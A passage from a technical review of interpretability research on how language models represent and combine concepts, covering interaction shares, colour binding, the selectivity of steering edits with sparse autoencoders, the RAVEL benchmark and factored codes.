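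These interaction shares are for the output of an attention block, before it joins the residual stream. The next layer receives the whole stream, of which this output may be a small part, so the interaction share there may be very different. Suppose the attention block adds a main effect of (1, 0) and an interaction of (0, 2), so that the interaction share of its output is 80 per cent. If earlier layers have already put a main effect of (9, 0) into the stream, the totals are (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the interaction share of the stream is under 4 per cent.

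They also depend on the token position. The table's figures for people's colours were measured at the name in the question. At the next token, where the model has to give the answer, the deep-layer shares were only 15 to 19 per cent.

### Matching colours

Let a be +1 if Lina wears red and −1 if she wears blue, and let b be defined the same way for Niko. The sign of Shu's interaction is a × b, which is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so the interaction is a direction for "same colour". Changing Lina from blue to red creates a match if Niko wears red and breaks one if he wears blue. This is why the same change can move the activation in nearly opposite directions in the middle layers.

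Knowing who wears what doesn't require this interaction. One direction for Lina's colour and another for Niko's would be enough. Answering the question does require an interaction, but a different one. Let r be +1 if the question is about Lina and −1 if it is about Niko. The right answer is then

(a + b)/2 + (ar − br)/2

The products ar and br are interactions between a person's colour and the person asked about. In Qwen's middle layer, at the name in the question, each accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the squared length, while the match between the colours accounted for 29 per cent. At the answer position in the deep layer, ar and br together accounted for 7 per cent in Qwen and 9 per cent in Llama. The large interaction, the match between the colours, is thus between facts that the model has to bind, but it isn't the binding or the answer.

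The direction for matching colours also applies to new names. Shu estimated a single direction from 128 pairs of names and tested it on 64 other pairs, with the same colours and sentence templates. It captured 85 per cent of the squared length of the interaction for the new pairs in GPT-2, 80 per cent in Qwen and 89 per cent in Llama. An interaction may need only one dimension, so even a small informative subspace could contain it.

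The models also represented the match when it was irrelevant to the question. In the prompts with colours and geometric shapes, the interaction between two colours was about as strong when the question asked about shapes, and the interaction between two shapes was about as strong when it asked about colours. In Qwen, the shares were 59.5 per cent when the question asked about the same kind of value and 58.9 per cent when it asked about the other kind.

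Much of this interaction may come from the repetition of a word, since "red" occurs twice if both people wear red. To separate the colour from the word, Shu used prompts that define a code in which, for example, "crimson" and "cherry" both mean red. When people with matching colours had the same word, the interaction shares were 5.5 per cent in GPT-2, 48.0 per cent in Qwen and 56.2 per cent in Llama. When they had different words for the same colour, the shares fell to 0.5, 6.0 and 7.9 per cent.

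A classification test gives a similar result. Shu took the interaction direction from the two-colour prompts and used it to tell matching from differing values in prompts with three possible values. This classified 99.8 per cent of cases correctly in Qwen and 99.9 per cent in Llama, but only 67 per cent in GPT-2. When the prompts used different words for the same colour, accuracy dropped to 58 per cent in Qwen and 64 per cent in Llama, against 50 per cent by chance. The direction evidently responds mostly to repeated words and only weakly to the colours being the same.

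### One direction with opposite effects

Shu also used the removal and replacement test described earlier to test whether the match direction affects the answer. In all three models, the direction estimated from the training names brought the right answer's score closer to its original value than the reversed or random direction did, but the difference was tiny. The largest advantage was 0.012 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 to 50.3 per cent.

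The reversal in Qwen involves effects of the same order. Shu strengthened the match signal by adding a fixed vector when the colours matched and subtracting it when they differed. In prompts of the form "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple. The color of Rachel is", this edit raised the log-odds of the right colour over the other person's colour by 0.0030. In prompts that used the code for red and blue, the same vector at the same strength lowered them by 0.0022. The effect stayed positive in GPT-2 and Llama.

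The design of the measurement explains why the sign is unstable. It uses only prompts in which the two people have different colours, so the edit always subtracts the same vector. The right answer is orange in half of these prompts and purple in the rest. If the vector always pushed the model towards purple by the same amount, it would help as often as it hurt, and the average effect would be zero. There can be a net effect only if later layers respond to the vector differently from prompt to prompt. In Llama, Shu traced opposing contributions of this kind through the late layers, where paths through attention blocks alone lowered the right answer's score and paths through both attention and MLP blocks partly offset this.

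The result is weak evidence that the match direction has a special role. Random vectors of the same length moved Qwen's log-odds further, by 0.0104 in the first set of prompts and 0.0035 in the coded ones, with the same sign both times. The prompts also differed in length and answer words. The experiment does show that a direction can have a stable place in the activations of many prompts without a stable effect on the output.

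### Binding and mere co-occurrence

The two studies' shares are not directly comparable. Houghton and colleagues measured whole activations in natural text, and most of their total came from differences between 78 words. Shu measured the output of attention blocks on templates, with a total that covered only two colours. When Shu added the effect of whom the question was about to the total, the share for the match between colours fell to 0.4 per cent in GPT-2's middle layer, 29 per cent in Qwen's and 12 per cent in Llama's.

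The contrasts within Shu's study are more informative, because the models are the same and the measurements are similar. The interaction is large between two people's colours, where the task is to track which colour belongs to which person. It is small between the grammatical numbers of two nouns, since only the subject determines the verb's form, and close to zero between one entity's colour and another's geometric shape. This suggests that models build representations for combinations when a task depends on which things belong together, and mostly add the representations of concepts that merely occur together.

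Word repetition is a competing explanation, since the same word can name two people's colours but not both a colour and a geometric shape. The interaction fell when Shu used different words for the same colour, which favours this explanation, although some interaction remained in Qwen and Llama.

Binding doesn't always seem to need a large interaction, either. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B longer passages about people with several properties, such as birthplace and current home. In the middle layers, the activation for a city lay on a grid. One direction encoded whether the city belonged to the first or second person, and another encoded whether it was the first or second kind of fact. Moving an activation one step along the grid lowered the original answer's score and raised the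 score of the answer at the new position.

On such a grid, the effects of the person and the kind of fact add together. A model can thus record which facts belong to which person by giving each fact two coordinates, without a separate direction for every combination. But Dai and colleagues searched for the directions that best predict the two coordinates, so the grid would not show any interaction outside those few directions.

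Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) ran the closest test of concepts that only co-occur, in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*. They built documents from short sentences, switching the language between English and German every three sentences and the topic between houses and fields every four. The two variables are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch. They measured the residual stream in the middle layer of ten models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

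The interaction share ranged from 5.2 to 16.8 per cent, with a mean of 10.1 per cent. Noise accounts for about half of this, since artificial data with exactly additive effects and the same noise gave a mean of 5.2 per cent. The researchers also estimated the effects from half of the documents and used them to predict the average activation for each combination in the other half. An additive model explained 81.0 per cent of the variance, and a model that gave each combination its own average explained 78.2 per cent. The interaction was therefore too small or too unreliable for modelling it to improve the predictions.

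Zhang and Marin-Llobet found overlapping main effects with a small interaction, whereas Houghton and colleagues had found nearly orthogonal main effects with a sizeable interaction for nouns and verbs. In Zhang and Marin-Llobet's study, the planes for language and topic came within 54 degrees of each other, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional space. Even so, removing the language plane eliminated 84 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of a probe for language timing, but only 2.8 per cent for topic timing.

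### What this suggests for shape, domain and register

The claims here about shape, domain and register are inferences, since neither study tested them. A text's shape, domain and register usually occur together without any need to work out which belongs to which. They also have no values in common, so a text's register can't match its domain in the way that two people's colours can match. Whether Shu's large interactions come from binding or repetition, interactions should be smaller for these three concepts. Their share seems most likely to be closer to the 5 to 17 per cent for the language and topic timers than to the 49 to 82 per cent for the colours. Nadaf's finding that style directions largely coincide across medicine, finance, sports and code supports this for register and domain.

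The analogy is imperfect because Shu's near-zero figure compares one entity's colour with another's geometric shape, whereas shape, domain and register are properties of the same text. The language and topic timers do describe the same document, but they measure the time since the language or topic changed, not the language or topic itself. The models also represented the topic timer only weakly, with probes scoring 40 to 53 per cent where guessing would give 33.

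Some combinations are so conventional that they resemble single words. A list about cooking is often a recipe, and a formal list about law is often a contract or a statute. A model may learn features specific to recipes that are not features of lists or cooking in general, just as it learns features of "walk" as a verb. If so, the interaction would be strong for a few familiar combinations and weak for the rest, and averaging over all combinations would hide it.

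Edits could also be inaccurate even if interactions account for only a small share of the activations' squared length overall. If domain dominates the activations, as word identity does in the study of nouns and verbs, register could account for 5 per cent of the squared length and its interactions for another 5 per cent. The average edit from casual to formal would then miss by √(5/10), or about 71 per cent, of the correct edit's length.

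### Small models and narrow prompts

These results may not generalise, because both studies used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and Shu's prompts follow a few templates with two people and a handful of colours. Larger models might separate concepts better, or might have the capacity to store many more combinations.

Model size alone doesn't seem to change the interaction share much within the range tested. The share for word and part of speech was 23 to 24 per cent in all three Pythia models and 10 to 12 per cent in all three OPT-BabyLM models, although the largest model in each family has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Zhang and Marin-Llobet found interaction shares between 12.1 and 15.9 per cent in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no trend by size.

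Models of very different sizes also share some mechanisms for binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". All nine found the answer by combining three mechanisms, which used the position of the relevant clause, the word bound to the answer, and a direct pointer to the answer. This is evidence that binding in small models is not peculiar to their size, though the paper did not measure interaction shares.

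Their results strengthen the objection about narrow prompts. Earlier work had found that position explains the answers well when a prompt has two or three clauses. With 20 clauses, each linking three words, position still explained the answers well for the first and last clauses, but in Gemma-2-2B it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers for the middle clauses. Shu's prompts, with only two people, may therefore show an unusually simple version of binding. Shu's figures also vary with small changes to the prompts. When Shu asked for a code word instead of the colour or geometric shape itself, the interaction between values of the same kind fell from 41 to 6 per cent in GPT-2, but only from 59 to 54 per cent in Qwen.

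Training data may matter more than model size. The interaction between word and part of speech was about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the OPT-BabyLM models, and the Pythia models were trained on about 100 times as many tokens. The two families also differ in other ways, so the data may not be the cause. But Li and Webb (2026) show directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that data can change how a network represents the same task. They trained small transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens.

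When any token could play either role, swapping the internal representations of A and B changed the answer to fit the other pattern in 98 per cent of cases. When each token always had the same role in training, the swap almost never changed the answer in this way, although these networks were about as accurate on familiar data as the others. If more varied training also strengthens interactions in language models, studies of small models could underestimate how much the largest models store about particular combinations.

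## Does changing one concept leave the others alone?

Mueller and colleagues tested whether concepts that can be read separately and show no interaction, such as register and domain, can also be edited separately. Using sentences whose concepts they controlled, they found that this was mostly not the case. Concepts are "entangled" here if an edit aimed at one also changes others, so the main measure is selectivity.

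### Features that track one concept

Mueller and colleagues published the study at the ACL conference in July 2026. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then scored how well the features matched the concepts. One score measures whether a feature helps predict one concept or several. It is 1 for a feature that helps with only one concept and 0 for one that helps equally with all of them. With four concepts, a feature equally useful for two and useless for the others scores 0.5. All the autoencoders scored high, but the raw coordinates of the activations did not.

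The autoencoders did badly on the opposite score, which measures whether a concept depends on one feature or many. A probe's performance generally kept improving with up to about ten features, so steering a single feature uses only part of the model's information about a concept.

Ordinary probes matched the concepts better than any single autoencoder feature until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data reached about 0.9. In the middle layers, a probe for one concept was almost always right about that concept and no better than chance on the others. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to change one concept without changing the others.

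### Edits with many side effects

They then steered towards each value, such as "science", and used the final-layer probe to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The results form a grid, with a row for each edit and a column for each measured value.

Selectivity, as defined earlier, uses the entries in a row to compare an edit's effect on its target with its summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Independence uses the entries in a column, dividing the effect of a value's own edit on that value by the summed effects that edits to other concepts have on it.

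Selectivity and independence can differ a lot. Suppose a register edit changes the register score by 4 and the domain score by 2, while a domain edit changes domain by 4 and register by 0.5. The register edit has a selectivity of 4/2 = 2, but register has an independence of 4/0.5 = 8. Someone who wants to make a legal text casual without making it less legal needs a selective register edit. Independence matters more to someone who wants to edit other things without changing register.

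The table gives the mean for each autoencoder, with the best single feature or concept in brackets. ReLU autoencoders keep every positive feature activation, and Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest. Shift autoencoders learn from differences between the activations of two sentences. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

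| Autoencoder, correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
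| Shift, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.29, which appears three times in the table, means that the side effects add up to 1/0.29, or about 3.4 times the effect on the target. That total covers seven to nine values, depending on the target concept, so the average side effect is about 40 to 50 per cent as large as the intended effect. An edit that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so these edits favour their targets, but not by much.

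The ratio somewhat overstates the side effects. A push from active towards passive changes the scores of both values, so one side effect can count twice. The ratio also falls as a study measures more concepts, even if the edit stays the same. It is most useful for comparing methods on the same set of concepts.

Correlated training data doesn't explain the poor selectivity. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two. The method of choosing features doesn't explain it either. A feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues also selected features by their estimated effect on the final probe. Editing these features had larger effects but was slightly less selective. This makes sense because selecting for a large effect on the target doesn't exclude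 features with side effects.

### Additive but not selective

Despite these side effects, steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. An R² of 0.98 means the typical error is about 14 per cent of the spread in the actual effects.

These results are compatible because additivity requires only that the later layers behave almost linearly. Let vᵢ be the edit for concept i, J the matrix that approximates the later layers, and wⱼ the weights of the probe for concept j. The effect of the edit on concept j is wⱼᵀJvᵢ. Making edits 1 and 2 together changes concept j by wⱼᵀJ(v₁ + v₂), which is the sum of their separate effects for any J.

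Selectivity requires wⱼᵀJvᵢ to be close to zero whenever i and j are different concepts. We can't determine this from the angle between v₁ and v₂, because J can turn two orthogonal edits into changes that affect the same score. So even if two directions are orthogonal, or their effects don't interact, changing one concept may still change the other.

Additivity does make the side effects easier to correct. In the example above, the register edit changed register by 4 and domain by 2. Applying half of the domain edit in reverse cancels the change in domain and reduces the change in register only from 4 to 3.75. Mueller and colleagues did not try this. The correction would require an edit for every side effect that matters, and it couldn't turn down a feature that is already at zero in a ReLU or Top-K autoencoder.

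The evidence for additivity is also weaker for the shift autoencoders than for the other two types. Mueller and colleagues applied them at the final layer, where the probe also reads the concepts. With no layers in between, J has no effect, so the effects on a linear probe's scores have to add, which guarantees the R² of 1.00. The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders edit a middle layer, so the later layers could have produced an interaction, but they produced almost none.

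### How far the result reaches

The final-layer probe is a proxy for the model's behaviour, and the two may differ. For instance, an edit to another concept might change the probe's score for tense without changing the tense of any word the model writes. The researchers also looked at some generated text. Gemma was given the prompt "Once upon a time," with an edit towards science, and it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. The domain changed, but the text was still a story. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit domain without changing shape, but it is a single example, and shape was not among the labelled concepts.

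The main selectivity scores are also limited because they come from the strongest edits, at five times the highest natural activation. Weaker edits might have had fewer side effects. The additivity test included some, but its R² depends mostly on the largest effects, and its only targets were science and positive sentiment.

The edits also change single dictionary features, not a low-dimensional subspace. Since each concept is spread over about ten features, a subspace that combined them might give a cleaner edit, but it might also include more of what the concepts share. The low scores therefore don't apply directly to small informative subspaces, although the argument about geometry does.

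### Do edits carry over to other contexts?

An edit can change only its target concept in the domain where researchers test it, yet fail in other domains. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares reading a concept with editing it when the domain changes. It uses hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

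Running each domain's linear map from items to categories in reverse gave a direction for each category. An item's predicted category was the one whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. Each edit subtracted one category's direction and added another's at the item's last token in every layer. Moving Paris from France to Germany, for example, counted as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

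Within a domain, the directions classified 52 to 93 per cent of items correctly in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the domain. The edits succeeded in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. These tests used parts of the hierarchy left out of the map's training data. For instance, a map learned from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania was tested on places in Asia and Africa.

When the researchers used a map from one domain in another, classification stayed fairly accurate for many pairs of domains, but edits worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never.

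For example, suppose athletes have the activation (1, 1) and scientists (−1, −1), and later layers use only the second entry. A map from another domain might supply the direction (1, 0). This direction classifies every person correctly because the two entries are always equal, but steering along it doesn't change the output.

Even within a single domain, directions that classify well can edit poorly. On a set of examples that all four models had answered correctly, Qwen3 14B's directions classified 80 per cent of organisms correctly, but edits succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases. The method of estimating the direction also matters. When the researchers averaged the activations of all items in a category instead of using the learned map, edits in Llama succeeded in 5 to 42 per cent of cases. Main effects in factorial experiments are averages of the same kind, so edits based on them may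 also be unreliable.

The subspaces in this study had about 150 to 250 dimensions, more than many of the informative subspaces described earlier. The researchers also transferred the rule for constructing an edit, which is harder than reusing a fixed vector. A direction from casual to formal language may transfer better between domains, since formality means much the same thing in law and cooking. Nadaf's finding that style directions largely coincide across domains supports this, but it doesn't show that the edits would work. Shu's match direction existed in both sets of prompts, yet it shifted Qwen's answers in opposite ways.

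Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used a small learned subspace to test edits across formats. In Gemma-2-2B, they found the subspace that encodes the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They then replaced one question's projection onto this subspace with another question's. If the other question's correct option was the fourth, the model should choose the fourth option, whatever its label.

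They learned the subspace from questions whose options were labelled with capital letters. When both questions in a pair used lowercase letters, copying the activation within this subspace from one to the other always moved the answer to the right position. When only the question they copied from used digits, this worked in 92.4 to 95.8 per cent of pairs. When the question they edited used digits, it worked in only 45.3 to 49.3 per cent, although the model normally answered 95.0 per cent of such questions correctly.

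The subspace therefore encodes position similarly for letters and digits, but the model doesn't rely on it equally in both formats. Three ways of learning the subspace gave similar results, so the asymmetry probably comes from the model rather than the method. Similarly, an activation change that edits register could work in a story but only half the time in a list.

### Motion and colour in a recurrent network

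Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report a much more selective intervention, but in a very different network, a recurrent one with 256 units that updates a single hidden state at each time step. It received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which of the two to report. The ten networks they trained were right about 87 per cent of the time.

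They then learned a change of coordinates that divides the hidden state into a motion part, a colour part and a remainder. They trained the motion part to contain enough information for the motion task, and did the same for colour. To test the division, they set one part to zero at every time step, converted the state back to its original coordinates and let the network continue.

With 15 dimensions in each part, removing the motion part reduced accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent, roughly to the level of guessing, while accuracy on colour fell by less than 4 per cent. Removing the colour part reduced accuracy on colour much more than on motion. By Mueller and colleagues' ratio, the selectivity is about 10, but only one other outcome was measured. With eight others, each losing 4 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.2.

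This worked only when the new coordinate axes did not have to be at right angles. Suppose motion moves the state along (1, 0) and colour moves it along (1, 1), so that 3 units of motion and 2 of colour give (5, 2). In coordinates that follow these two directions, setting colour to zero leaves (3, 0), with the motion intact. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so if it uses (1, 0) for motion, it has to use (0, 1) for the other coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (5, 0), which looks like 5 units of motion instead of 3. Two concepts can therefore overlap and still be edited separately, if the edit accounts for the overlap.

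The same networks show that orthogonal directions can be misleading. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each explained about three-quarters of the variation in its concept, and the two were almost exactly orthogonal. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent, so the network's decisions evidently depended on other dimensions.

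The researchers ran controls to check whether a flexible change of coordinates could separate any two things. They scored each division as the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. The learned coordinates averaged 0.26, while random coordinates with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and coordinates learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01.

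The method also failed when the tasks overlapped. In recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks, it separated two unrelated tasks, with best scores of 0.47 or 0.70 depending on the type of unit. It did not separate a comparison task from two variants that needed the same comparison, where no score exceeded 0.06. Selective editing may therefore depend on whether the model computes two things separately, as well as on finding the right coordinates.

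It is unclear how much of this applies to transformers. The recurrent network was trained on one narrow task that required it to use either motion or colour and ignore the other. A language model seldom has to ignore a text's register to use its domain. Saha and colleagues studied syntax and meaning in language models, but they tested those subspaces by checking which sentences were nearest neighbours in them, not by removing either subspace and measuring the model's output.

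### Isolating one fact about a city

The longest-running tests of selective editing in language models concern facts. The RAVEL benchmark, introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. *SAEBench* (2025), which adapts RAVEL to sparse autoencoders, gives the example of making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

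*HyperDAS* (2025) describes the benchmark's score as the average of a cause score and an isolation score. The cause score is the percentage of edits that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, which averages to 50. Replacing everything the model knows about Paris with what it knows about Tokyo also gets about 50, because it changes the other attributes along with the target. A score of 60 is therefore only about 10 points better than either of these edits.

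*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes a version of RAVEL in which half of the prompts are about the edited attribute and half are about another one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
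| Selected coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

The learned subspace comes from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a set of directions until swapping them between prompts gives the expected answers. It was the best method for every attribute, beating whole-activation swaps by 10 to 23 points. Autoencoder features were 10 points better than the whole activation for continents, but between 1 point worse and 4 points better for countries and languages. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that autoencoder features work poorly for selective edits. Principal components did no better, so choosing among the directions of greatest variance doesn't solve the problem.

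Country was the hardest attribute for the learned subspace in both models. One possible reason is that a city's country determines its continent and strongly predicts its language. If changing Paris's country to Japan also leads a model to place Paris in Asia, the benchmark counts a sensible inference as a side effect. Shape, domain and register don't determine one another, so they may be easier to isolate than facts about a city. They are still associated, though, and a model that continues a text as a contract might reasonably make it more formal.

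Two newer methods have not changed this conclusion. Muratore and Mathis learn their subspace from the model's own answers, without labelled examples of what each edit should produce. Their method scored below distributed alignment search on RAVEL for every model and attribute they measured, but above the other published methods in all but one case. *C²R* (2026) describes a way of training sparse autoencoders that reduced the splitting of one concept across several features but left RAVEL scores about the same. Splitting was the main flaw that Mueller and colleagues found in their features before steering them, and this result suggests that reducing it isn't enough to make edits selective.

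### Training for selective edits

If separate features don't guarantee selectivity, researchers can make it part of the training objective. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does this for RAVEL's language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of distributed alignment search. The training loss has one term for changing a city's language and another for preserving its five other attributes. The second term penalises side effects that a method trained only to change the language could ignore.

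In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with GPT-2 and fictional biographies. They trained a sparse autoencoder with one feature reserved for each of six kinds of fact, such as university or birth date, and penalised correlation between these features and the rest. They then asked the model about one fact while strengthening the feature for another. For example, if they asked for a person's birth date and strengthened the university feature, the model should name the person's university.

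At the best strength, 85 per cent of these swaps produced the right fact about the right person. Removing the penalty on correlation, and with it this separation, harmed editing much more than it harmed reading the concept. No strength tested then gave more than 5 per cent correct swaps, although the reserved features still matched the right kind of fact in about 70 per cent of cases.

Selectivity also depended on the strength of the edit. At five times the best strength, only 23 per cent of swaps gave the right answer. Another 64 per cent gave the right kind of fact but the wrong one, such as a major in geography for someone who had studied physical therapy. In these cases, the edit changed which kind of fact the model gave but also disturbed the model's information about the person.

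Muratore and Mathis found that training for direct edits also helps when the target is a small subspace. They trained a controller to move the multiple-choice answer to any requested position, without copying from another question. When they learned the subspace and the controller together, 94.8 per cent of requests succeeded. The same kind of controller succeeded on 81.7 per cent of requests with a subspace from distributed alignment search, 83.9 per cent with the main principal components, and 34.2 per cent with a random subspace. They measured only whether the answer moved to the requested position, so the effects on other concepts are unknown.

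## Why would training separate concepts or combine them?

Unless researchers add a penalty for side effects, training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token accurately. Whether concepts end up separate therefore depends on what prediction requires and how much capacity the model has. In this section, a code for several concepts is separate if their directions are orthogonal and their effects add, and combined if particular combinations have an effect beyond that sum, which is the interaction measured in earlier sections.

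### The cost of storing every combination

Suppose a text has three hidden properties with three possible values each, and a model must track how likely each value is. It could store a probability for each of the 27 combinations, which takes 26 dimensions because the probabilities sum to 1. Or it could store the probabilities for each property separately, which takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* calls these the joint and the factored code. With N such properties, the joint code needs 3^N − 1 dimensions and the factored code needs 2N. Of the joint code's 26 dimensions, 6 represent main effects, 12 represent pairwise interactions and 8 represent three-way interactions. The factored code keeps only the main effects.

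The model loses no information by dropping them if its beliefs about the properties are independent, because it can recover the probability of any combination by multiplying the probabilities of the individual properties. The paper proves that independent beliefs stay independent as the model reads more tokens if the evidence in each token splits into a separate factor for each property.

To see whether training produces a joint or a factored code, the researchers built sequences from five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step each process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together become one of 432 tokens. The separate symbols aren't visible in the token, so the network has to infer them from the statistics of the sequences. A joint code would need 242 dimensions, while a factored code would need only 10.

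In a four-layer transformer, the number of dimensions that held 95 per cent of the variance began at about 100, fell below the factored prediction and then levelled off at 11. A joint code would have needed 135. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the outcome.

The researchers also tested whether the subspaces overlap by varying one process at a time, holding the others fixed, and running PCA on the resulting activations. The dimension counts for the five processes summed to 14, while all five sets of activations together needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were fully separate. Before training, the sum was far larger. The separation already appears in the initial token vectors, which span about 12 dimensions, as many as separate codes for the five symbols would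 need.

Both tests count variance, so they could miss interactions that account for less than 5 per cent of it.

### When the parts depend on one another

Training can separate processes even when they depend on each other. In one experiment, each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it in a chain, so their states were correlated. The network still learned a factored code because the evidence in each token split into one factor per process.

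Noise breaks that condition. Suppose two hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token reports both, but half of the time a random token replaces the true one. After the token (1, 1), the combination (1, 1) has a probability of 62.5 per cent and each of the others has 12.5 per cent. Each bit is 1 with a probability of 75 per cent. Multiplying these separate probabilities gives only 56.25 per cent for the pair, because they don't capture that the report is either right about both bits or random for both.

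When the researchers added noise of this kind to the five processes, the networks first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the noise level. With 20 per cent noise, they stayed close to the factored code, even though that code made their predictions worse. With more noise, they gradually expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

The paper presents this as evidence that transformers have a built-in preference for factored codes. A simpler explanation is that models first learn whatever most improves prediction. In the two-bit example, the separate probabilities capture 84 per cent of the information in the token, so any learner that starts with the largest gains would look factored at first. Either way, the experiments suggest that transformers learn main effects early and interactions later, if the interactions are needed for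 prediction.

How far this extends to language models is uncertain, because the networks were small and most of the sequences had eight tokens. The paper suggests that large models face extreme pressure to factor because the world has so many parts. A joint code for 20 two-valued properties would need over a million dimensions, so no model can store every combination of everything. But all combinations of four shapes, four domains and three registers need only 47 dimensions, which would easily fit in a 4,096-dimensional stream.

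### Recognising combinations that training left out

Separate codes can also help a model handle combinations of concepts that were missing from its training data. In the earlier example, casual cooking text sits at (0, 0), "legal" adds (1, 0) and "formal" adds (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we train a classifier to recognise legal text using casual cooking, casual legal and formal legal texts, but no formal recipes. The boundary with the widest margin labels a text as legal if its first entry exceeds 0.5. A formal recipe sits at (0.6, 0.8), so the classifier wrongly labels it as legal. If "formal" added (0, 1) instead, the recipe would sit at (0, 1) and the classifier would label it correctly. The weights (1, −0.75) would separate legal from cooking texts even with the overlap, but maximising the margin on the three kinds of training text doesn't produce those weights.

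Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They assume the following:

- There are k concepts with two values each, and a fixed encoder gives every combination one vector.
- Gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each concept, using the cross-entropy loss.
- The classifiers are right about every combination after training on any permitted set. The permitted sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those with one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept.
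- The classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from.

Under these assumptions, each vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the steps that change different concepts must be at right angles. The proof relies on gradient descent on this loss approaching the widest-margin boundary. For the probabilities to agree across training sets, every training point has to lie on the margin, so changing another concept leaves a classifier's score unchanged. The classifier's weights then point along the step that changes its own concept, so the steps for other concepts are at right angles to that step. This structure is also sufficient, not just necessary.

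A linear readout needs few dimensions. To classify k concepts in every combination, it needs at least k, however many values each concept has. One direction per concept can be enough if the concept's values lie in order along it, because each value can then have the highest score within its own interval. A higher minimum, 1 + k(n − 1) for n values per concept, applies only in an idealised case where the readout's scores take just two values. For three concepts with four values each, the minimum is 3 in general and 10 in the idealised case.

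Real models only partly fit this pattern. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images combined properties such as shape, colour, size and position in many ways. A sum of one vector per property explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The researchers first gave all directions equal variance and discarded those that the classifiers didn't use, so these figures aren't comparable with the interaction shares in earlier sections. Steps that change different properties had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

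Models with more additive codes were also better at recognising properties in unseen combinations after their classifiers had trained on 10 per cent of the combinations. Better training could explain this correlation by improving both additivity and recognition.

The theorem describes what a model with linear readouts would need to generalise perfectly, but it does not show that training will produce a model that meets those requirements. A language model's later layers can read an activation non-linearly, so they might generalise from representations that the theorem rules out.

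### Which colour belongs to which shape

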